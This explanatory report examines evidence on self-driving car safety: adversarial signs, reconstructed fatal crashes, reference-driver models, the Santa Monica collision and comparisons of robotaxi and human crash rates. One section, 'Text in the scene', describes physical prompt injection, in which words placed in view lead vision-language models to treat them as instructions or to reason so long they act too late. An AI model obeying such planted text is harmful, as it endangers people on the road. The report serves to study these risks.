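If s is 50% and there are five moments, a sign stays hidden only 3% of the time, while a false sign registers 97% of the time. If the stickers that fooled 84.8% of frames had to work at ten such moments, they would succeed about 19% of the time. Real moments are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but needing to succeed repeatedly still lowers the rate. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier work in this way, some hiding methods with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. The car's memory also makes false signs, such as the one in the McDonald's commercial, more effective, because the car has to detect them only once.

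Memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 had none and still read all six altered signs, and C2 was the only car that failed even though it had memory. The altered signs may have been too specific to the networks that Wang and colleagues used to design them.

Wang and colleagues checked dashboard displays in low-speed tests on sunny afternoons, and none of the cars was a robotaxi. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

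These tests are a reason to be cautious about high success rates from simulators. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports up to 100% success with anamorphic images, which look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. The images worked within 7 to 8 metres of the simulated car, which a car at 30 mph covers in about 0.6 seconds. Street artists use the same trick to fool people, so these images may not show any difference between human and machine vision.

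### Text in the scene

Models that combine vision and language can read, so someone can also mislead them by putting words in the scene. The model may treat the words as an instruction, a problem researchers call prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies such attacks. In *CHAI* (2025), text in the scene changed robotic systems' actions as well as their descriptions of it.

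*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines a different effect, in which text makes the model reason for so long that a correct answer can arrive too late. At 30 mph, one extra second adds about 13 metres to the stopping distance, roughly the distance needed for hard braking itself.

People also obey text, and a convincing fake detour sign would fool most drivers. But a driver who reads "stop" on a T-shirt knows that the word is not an instruction to traffic. A model's ability to read can lead it to treat the word as one, an error that people rarely make. The danger to a robotaxi depends on how much control its software gives to such a model. An independent check of each proposed path, like Waymo's, could block a dangerous manoeuvre but might well allow an unnecessary stop.

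### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers disagree about why small alterations work. Some think they exploit random defects in a network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot perceive but that do predict what the photographs show.

They call any measurable property of an image a feature. Let y be the true category, say +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the value of the feature in image x. The feature is useful if

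E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images, so the feature tends to point to the right animal. It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging small alteration δ:

E[min y × f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, ear shape might score 0.8 on the first measure, and a small alteration might lower that by 0.1 at most. Ear shape is then robust, because it still scores at least 0.7. A faint pattern in the fur might score only 0.3, and an alteration might lower that by 0.5, to −0.2, so that the pattern points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, because both improve its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

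To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a network misread them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. An invisibly altered photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to people. They trained a new network on only this collection, and it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training images could not have helped it, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns in the alterations, and these must contain real information about cats and dogs.

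People cannot see these faint patterns, unlike the water that a network might use as a shortcut for identifying boats. An alteration designed for one network often fools another because separately trained networks can learn the same patterns. Engineers can train networks to avoid the patterns. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

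Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had built some adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular trained network. Retraining might remove a blind spot, but a new network trained on the same data would probably learn the same faint patterns that make other adversarial examples work.

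### Whether people share the mistakes

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often guess how a machine will misread an altered image, which they should be unable to do if machines rely on patterns that people cannot see. In the experiment, 200 people saw 48 images that look like abstract patterns but that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each image, they chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

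People did more than match colours. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had called a bagel, 91% of people picked the network's first choice more often than chance would predict. In another version, people said what each image was, choosing from all 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Chance is only about 2% in that version, so someone could beat it and still disagree with the network on most images.

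*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the result. It found that agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image, and it attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In new experiments that controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

People can also guess a machine's mistake without making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone showed people handwritten digits with altered pixels, such as a 4 that a network had read as a 7, and asked which digit the machine had seen. Most people guessed better than chance, but they still recognised the original digit. Similarly, a driver might guess that software would misread a stop sign with stickers on it, but would still stop.

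The altered sign is still good evidence that different things trigger machine and human errors, even if the machine's reading is less mysterious than it first seems. Meaningless patterns are weaker evidence, because people had no correct answer to give and many of their guesses tended toward the network's answer.

### From a possible error to a crash

Experiments with altered signs show that a car can be fooled, but not how often this happens in traffic. That depends on how many signs a car passes, what share of them somebody has altered, and how often an altered sign fools the car. The experiments measure only the last. If one stop sign in 100,000 had stickers that could fool a car, a car that misread 85% of those altered signs would miss about one stop sign in 118,000 because of the stickers. Nobody seems to have measured the real share of altered signs, and it may be much lower.

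Anyone who wants to cause a crash also has simpler methods. Taking down a stop sign requires no knowledge of neural networks and endangers human drivers as well. The missing sign might even be less dangerous for a robotaxi than for a human driver. The Gradient points out that a company operating in a limited area can keep a detailed map of it. If the map includes the stop sign, the car could still stop when the sign is missing or unreadable. Maps help less with temporary signs, such as those in construction zones.

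There appears to be no public record of investigators tracing a road crash to an adversarial sign or image. This is weaker evidence that projected images have caused no crashes than that stickers have caused none, because light leaves nothing behind at the roadside. A car's saved camera footage would still show the image, but investigators could easily overlook a stop sign that appeared for half a second in a commercial.

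## Reconstructed crashes: what faster reactions would prevent

Most crashes happen because a driver notices a hazard too late or is going too fast to stop for it. Computer drivers should avoid some of these crashes because they react sooner than people. Researchers have tried to estimate how many by reconstructing crashes that human drivers had.

### A child 15 metres ahead

Imagine a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead. The car holds its speed until the driver reacts, then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If v is the starting speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and d the distance to the child, then

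impact speed = √(v² − 2a × (d − v × t))

as long as the driver reacts before reaching the child. If the figure under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

A driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds, as a computer might, travels 4 metres before braking and hits the child at about 11 mph. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds, as a surprised person might, travels 16 metres in that time and hits the child at the full 30 mph. The slower impact has about a seventh of the energy.

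But a computer can't react to a child it hasn't recognised. If its software needs 1.2 seconds to recognise the child, the car hits the child at 30 mph, as the human driver does. Engineers can reduce phantom braking by making the car wait until an object has appeared in several frames in a row. If that adds half a second to the computer's reaction, the impact speed rises from 11 to about 24 mph.

The table gives the impact speed for the same child, 15 metres ahead, at three starting speeds.

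| Starting speed | Reaction in 0.3 s | Reaction in 0.8 s | Reaction in 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 11 mph | 24 mph | 30 mph |
| 25 mph | Stops in time | 14 mph | 23 mph |
| 20 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 10 mph |

A person who takes 1.2 seconds to react at 20 mph does slightly less harm than a computer that takes 0.3 seconds at 30 mph. At 18 mph the person would stop in time. So the speed a driver chooses beforehand can matter as much as how fast the driver reacts.

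### The driver-error figure

Much of the hope for computer drivers comes from the statistic that Cummings objected to. Driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94% of crashes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). This does not necessarily mean that removing the driver would prevent 94% of crashes.

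Replacing human drivers with software would not necessarily prevent every crash attributed to driver error, because the software still has to make the same judgments. If a person misjudges a gap in traffic and turns in front of a truck, the crash counts as driver error. Software that misjudges the gap in the same way will have the same crash.

The figure also reduces each crash to one cause. It comes from a federal survey in which investigators assigned every crash a "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the last event in the chain. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) gives an example from the survey. A woman was driving down a curve in the rain, at close to the 40 mph limit, when her car hit 6 millimetres of standing water, spun across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. Investigators named the bald rear tyres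 as the critical reason and listed her speed and the wet road as associated factors.

The 94% therefore excludes this crash, although a slower driver might have stayed on the road, and includes others that a better driver alone could not have prevented. It is neither an estimate of the share of crashes a perfect driver would prevent nor an upper limit on that share.

Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, expect computer drivers to eliminate the many crashes that impaired, distracted or reckless people cause. But they are unsure whether software could avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

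### What better perception would prevent

Mueller and colleagues used the survey's case files to estimate how many crashes would be prevented if drivers merely saw everything and stayed awake. The files covered 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. They sorted the drivers' contributions to the crashes into five categories close to the five steps of driving.

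| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other driver factor | Distraction, poor visibility, recognising a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
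| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

The first two rows add up to 33%, the share of crashes that better perception and constant alertness would prevent. The other 67% could remain if computer drivers made the same decisions as people. The last three rows add up to more than 67% because a crash can have several contributing factors. The first row was 24% in news reports from June 2020, but IIHS later changed it to 23%.

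A third may be too high, because it assumes that every vehicle is self-driving. It also assumes, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges, that the sensors work perfectly and the systems never malfunction. The perception category also includes poor visibility, which affects cameras too. On the other hand, the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy drivers are more common, and it predates the spread of smartphones. Both gaps probably make the figure too low for today's roads.

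Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) is a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities that promotes public understanding of self-driving vehicles. It objected to the main assumption in a reply quoted in Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*. PAVE called the five categories valuable but saw no reason to assume that engineers would build cars that perceive a hazard and then respond to it unsafely. It compared this to pointing out that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. It also said that no developer had suggested letting passengers put speed ahead of safety, and that computers have a huge advantage in carrying out manoeuvres.

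This assumption greatly affects the estimate. In the survey, speeding contributed to 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. If computer drivers avoided all of those as well as the 34% first published, they would prevent 72% of crashes. That is a best case, since some crashes involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and some of the speeding drivers might have crashed anyway.

The Camry crash illustrates why the best case is too generous. The car was travelling near the posted limit, so a computer driver that only obeyed the limit could have lost control on the same curve. In 2022, Mueller described obeying traffic laws as a starting point and said computer drivers would also have to drive defensively and adapt to the conditions. IIHS had already given the example of driving more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians.

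PAVE was right that the IIHS estimate of a third is not a forecast, and the estimate was conditional from the start. But PAVE was too confident that developers would avoid planning errors. Waymo's cars have slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then passed them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Presumably the software detected something worth stopping for and then chose the wrong time to go.

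### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes

Waymo's researchers tried a more direct approach by putting the company's software into simulations of real crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates suggesting that an ADS would need to drive more than 10 billion miles to show statistically whether it prevents deaths. That is over 30 times what Waymo has driven so far. Simulating past fatal crashes gives some evidence much sooner.

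The researchers started with the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, because Waymo's robotaxis operated there. They could reconstruct the vehicles' paths and speeds from police records for 72 crashes. Of these, 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist (Claims Journal, 2021).

In each crash, Scanlon and colleagues identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and a responder, who had to react. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software was the initiator in 52 of the resulting 91 simulations and the responder in 39.

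When the software replaced the driver who initiated each crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) attributes this to driving consistently and obeying the rules, such as yielding properly, choosing adequate gaps and stopping for signals. This is an easy test, though, because the original drivers were in the sample for doing something surprising that killed somebody, and police had reported many of the drivers in these crashes as impaired. An ordinary sober person would probably have avoided most of them too.

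The responder's role is harder because somebody else creates the danger. In that role, the software avoided 82% of the crashes (32 of 39) and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit its car from behind, as in the original crash.

Scanlon and colleagues in effect ran each simulation only once, because they did not vary the details of the reconstruction or the software's performance. If the software missed a pedestrian in one attempt out of 50, a single run would probably not reveal it. They also compared the software with the people who had actually crashed, but a sober driver who was watching the road would be a better comparison.

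### A simulated attentive driver

Researchers compare an automated driving system with a reference driver model, a simulated attentive human who faces the same conflict. Waymo calls its version NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is always attentive and performs consistently, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) that no such human driver exists.

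People's reaction times depend on the situation, so a fixed time, like the 1.2 seconds in the earlier example, is too simple a model. It also isn't always clear when to start timing. A car that runs a red light appears suddenly, while one that inches into an intersection becomes a threat gradually. NIEON therefore uses a model by Johan Engström and others, in which the response time depends on how the conflict develops and when it departs from what the driver expected. They fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

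Scanlon and colleagues returned to the Chandler crashes and found 16 in which Waymo's software, as the responder, had needed an urgent manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 of them. NIEON prevented 10 and made another 5 less severe. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk as NIEON did.

These results suggest that fast reactions play a limited role. The software was the responder in 36 simulations, excluding three in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. It needed an urgent manoeuvre in only 16, so it must have avoided the other 20 crashes through ordinary driving, such as keeping a safe speed and distance. Ordinary driving also avoided all 52 crashes in which it was the initiator. In total, the software avoided 72 crashes without an emergency response and 12 with one, and the attentive human model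 would have prevented nearly as many of the crashes that called for an emergency response. The sample is small and from one suburb, but most of the benefit seems to come from driving in a way that avoids emergencies.

NIEON cannot measure how well the ADS drove before the conflict. The simulated human starts with the speed and position the ADS had chosen, even if the ADS was going too fast, so that the comparison measures only the emergency response.

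The same feature can hide the effect of a software change. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a software release that braked earlier in some situations, slowing down where the previous release had passed. This led to more simulated collisions. The change looked minor in comparison with the reference model because it also altered when the model began evasive manoeuvres. The release still met Waymo's acceptance criteria.

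### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the company's account. The child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

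On March 3, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

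If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², a delay of only about 0.3 seconds in the simulated human's braking, relative to the robotaxi's, explains the difference between 6 and 14 mph. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible without assuming an especially slow human.

But the claim is about an attentive human already driving at 17 mph, assuming the model worked as Scanlon and colleagues describe. A careful person might have been going slower, because it was drop-off time, there was a school on the corner, and a line of cars could hide a child. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation five days after the collision, also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Scanlon and colleagues class "managing occlusions" (allowing for what may be hidden from view) as conflict avoidance, the part of driving that NIEON leaves out.

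At 15 mph, the robotaxi would just have missed her, because braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one travelling at 15 mph in a slightly shorter distance. A person with the simulated human's reactions would have had to be driving at about 12 or 13 mph to stop in time. Some drivers go that slowly past a school at drop-off, but it is uncertain how many.

Waymo also deserves some credit under the same calculation, because its robotaxi was driving below the 25 mph limit. At 25 mph, with the same distance left for braking, it would have hit her at 19 mph or more. Many human drivers go at the limit or above it, but the simulated human was given the robotaxi's lower speed.

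The NTSB's figures do not establish whether the robotaxi broke the school zone's 15 mph limit. The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of the zone, and a car that left it at 15 mph would have needed only gentle acceleration to reach 17. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that investigators had found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's preliminary text contains no conclusion on that point.

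NHTSA is asking more broadly whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school. It has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and how they detect children and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The Straits Times mentioned the Santa Monica investigation when NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry on November 9, but reported no outcome.

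Waymo (2026) has introduced a newer reference driver, ReD, that might improve on the earlier model. Developed with Delft University of Technology, ReD simulates a driver who holds beliefs about what other road users will do, updates them as the situation develops, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise. Waymo claims that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

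Judging the Santa Monica collision requires that ability, but the 14 mph estimate came from the earlier model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a ReD estimate for the same collision.

The evidence for ReD so far comes from conflicts that don't involve a child hidden behind a parked car. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with findings on human behaviour in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle enters the lane, and another vehicle fails to yield at an intersection. Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result, though the company has released the research code so that outsiders can test it.

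### Errors that a replay leaves out

A more basic limit of replaying human crashes is that the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out situations that people handle easily and only software fails in. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their 72 crashes might not represent those an ADS would have if widely used.

The effect could be large. Suppose human drivers crash 100 times in a billion traffic situations. A computer driver avoids 90 of those crashes but fails in one of every 10 million situations that people handle without trouble, which adds 100 new crashes. A replay of the human crashes would show a 90% reduction, although the total had risen from 100 to 110. Waymo's low crash rate on real roads is evidence that its cars do not raise the total in this way, but that evidence comes from crash records, not the replays.

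Phantom braking is the clearest example of an error that a replay would miss. In a reconstructed rear-end crash, the vehicle in front slows for the same reason it did in the original crash. If an ADS brakes for a shadow where no person would have braked, researchers have no human crash to reconstruct. A replay would also miss the error behind the Cruise robotaxi's collision with the articulated bus.

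Waymo partly remedies this by testing its software on more than human crashes. *Collision Avoidance Testing* describes a set of over 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, drawn mainly from an analysis of Waymo's own driving data. To check the set, engineers reviewed cases in which a test driver took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. These cases can include errors that no person would make, because they arise from the software's own driving.

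Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles in 2019, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. All 47 carried a low risk of injury. A test fleet can only supply situations that its cars have met, which leaves out many rare ones.

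## Crash records: how often and in what ways each driver crashes

Crash records cover crashes of any cause, so they can include errors that a replay of human crashes would miss. Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Most data on human drivers comes from police reports. The two are hard to compare because companies have to report bumps that most people would never mention to the police.

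Raw crash counts are also hard to interpret without mileage. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But it drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and about 62 million over the following 18 months, so crashes per mile fell by more than half while the annual count tripled. Part of that fall may not be real, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, and some of the 2024 crashes may have happened with a safety driver on board.

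### Which crashes to count

Until that change, the order covered almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that had scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures somebody or causes damage above a threshold, such as $1,000 in California. Many drivers don't report even those. In 2019, police received no report of more than half of all US crashes, including roughly a third of those with injuries.

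In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the records comparable by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, leaving 736 crashes. The excluded incidents happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not real crashes (for example, a parking gate's arm had touched the car).

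For each crash, three reviewers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes whenever an airbag had gone off. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, they considered a police report unlikely. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They marked 80 crashes "yes" and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups.

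Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles this way during the study, all of them off the freeways. On the same types of road in the same urban areas, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The comparison depends heavily on where the line falls:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
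|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares Waymo crashes as minor as a scuffed bumper with human crashes serious enough for a police report. The middle row is the published result.

Teoh and colleagues tested their judgement by checking whether the companies' reports mentioned police involvement. They found it in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the 577 "no" crashes, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. That conclusion is doubtful, because these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes altogether, slightly more than the 159 they counted. However, someone who touches bumpers with a robotaxi may call the police over a scratch.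 If 180 is closer to the truth, and Waymo's count rises in proportion, its crash rate would be 64% below the human rate instead of 68%.

Comparisons can also mislead by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. That figure counts a collision between two cars once, even though it includes the miles driven by both, whereas a robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Waymo points out that the national figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the crash figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles on both sides of their comparison.

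### Waymo's crash rate

The overall 68% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, so chance does not plausibly explain it. The results vary widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and with one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

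The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because Waymo had 25 crashes there in 16 million miles. But the figure for human drivers covers an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile, so people driving on the same streets as Waymo probably crashed at a higher rate than that figure.

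This choice can greatly change the human crash rate. Waymo adjusts the rate to match the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. This gives 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues get 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap presumably comes from the choice of streets, although the periods also differ.

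Despite this, the reduction in injury crashes across all cities is almost the same in the two analyses, 81% and 82%. The close match is partly luck, because Waymo's analysis has higher injury rates for both drivers and the differences roughly cancel. Its rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67 per million miles, compared with 0.28 in the IIHS analysis, and its rate for people is 3.77, compared with 1.49. It is still reassuring that Waymo's cars keep a large advantage under such different choices.

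Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries comes from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo cars in crashes, and 31 of them were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. This adjustment assumes that trips with and without passengers are otherwise alike, which they may not be. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cause crashes elsewhere.

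The human drivers also used faster roads. Excluding freeways, about 20% of their crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, while none of Waymo's did. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either driver.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and others at Waymo published the company's newest peer-reviewed figures, a comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Waymo's safety page applies the same method to more recent mileage. The company selects the comparison, but it publishes its mileage and the identifying numbers of the crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

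Insurance claims can be used to compare crashes without relying on what people tell the police. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and others examined liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest generation of cars, so modern brakes and safety features explain little of the gap.

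Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, because people mostly file them against the party they hold responsible. This is a weakness when responsibility is unclear. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the claim will usually go to that driver's insurer.

### From crash rates to a crash mix

A rate ratio is the crash rate of the computer driver divided by that of human drivers. Dividing the ratio for one type of crash by the ratio for all crashes shows how the crash mix differs:

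(computer driver's share of a crash type) / (human share) = (rate ratio for that type) / (overall rate ratio)

Dividing a crash type's rate ratio by the overall rate ratio cancels out the mileage. For example, Waymo's rate ratio was 0.15 for single-vehicle crashes and 0.32 overall, so single-vehicle crashes made up about half as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of people's (0.15 / 0.32 = 0.47). The table gives the results for the main crash types in the IIHS data, with the last column calculated from the original counts.

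| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Waymo's share relative to the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | 1 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) | 0.5 |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) | 0.3 |
| Another vehicle hitting it from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | 1.9 |
| Side impact (T-bone or angle) | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 1.2 |
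| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) | 0.7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 3.8 |

Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead or crashed alone, and a much larger share of their crashes began when another driver hit them from behind. But the numbers are small. Four of the 64 crashes, about 6%, involved a single vehicle, and the 95% interval for that share, about 2% to 15%, includes the human share of 13%.

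The cyclist row covers too few crashes to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers. Waymo had 3 crashes involving cyclists in 50 million miles, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate, and the interval includes both a 62% reduction and a nearly fourfold increase. Companies also had to report even the lightest contact with a cyclist, while people rarely report such contact. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected at human rates.

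The difference in the mix of crash types is also clearer in Waymo's larger dataset. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of those expected from human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the shares are about 1% for Waymo and 7% for the human benchmark.

Side impacts made up a slightly larger share of Waymo's crashes than of people's in the IIHS analysis, but Waymo's injury data show one of the largest reductions in intersection crashes. The categories don't match exactly, and the IIHS data include crashes that hurt nobody. Perhaps Waymo's cars still have minor side impacts at intersections but avoid most of the violent ones.

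These records show only that computer and human drivers have different mixes of crash types. That difference could arise without any error unique to machines, since a sober person who never looked at a phone would also drive off the road less often and hit fewer cars from behind.

### The crash mix across companies

Mileage cancels out when researchers calculate each crash type's share of the total, so they can study the mix of crashes even for companies that keep their mileage secret. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers 2,450 distinct crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2026. Only 828 could be compared with human drivers' crashes, because the national sample of police-reported crashes used for the comparison ends in 2024. Up to 576 of those 828 involved a vehicle with no human driver on board.

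Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the companies' descriptions to sort the crashes into the national sample's categories. Jang defined a serious crash in several ways and counted a difference only if it appeared under all of them. Some definitions required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and others were based on what a reasonable person would have reported.

Two differences passed the test. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, usually a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of the computer drivers' crashes, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. If these were 10% of human crashes, for example, they would be 2.3% to 4.6% of the computer drivers' crashes. The computer drivers' share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

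Jang also compared how often each kind of driver was on the striking side of a rear-end crash:

striking ratio = (times it hit a vehicle ahead) / (times a vehicle behind hit it)

Computer drivers hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers as a group the ratio is exactly 1, since every rear-end crash between two of them has one striking car and one struck car. Excluding Waymo raised the computer drivers' ratio only to 0.143, but the interval then ran from 0 to 0.45 because so few crashes were left.

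The shortage of single-vehicle crashes among computer drivers is better supported than the shortage of crashes during turns across traffic. When Jang checked the language model against details that companies had entered in fixed fields, it had found every single-vehicle crash but had also mislabeled some other crashes as single-vehicle. These mistakes made the shortage look smaller than it was. No such check is possible for turns across traffic. Counting every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn gives an upper limit, and most of the comparisons still showed a shortage. But the shortage disappeared when Jang weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which computer drivers operate. Route planning may also contribute to the shortage, because a company that avoids awkward left turns will have fewer left-turn crashes.

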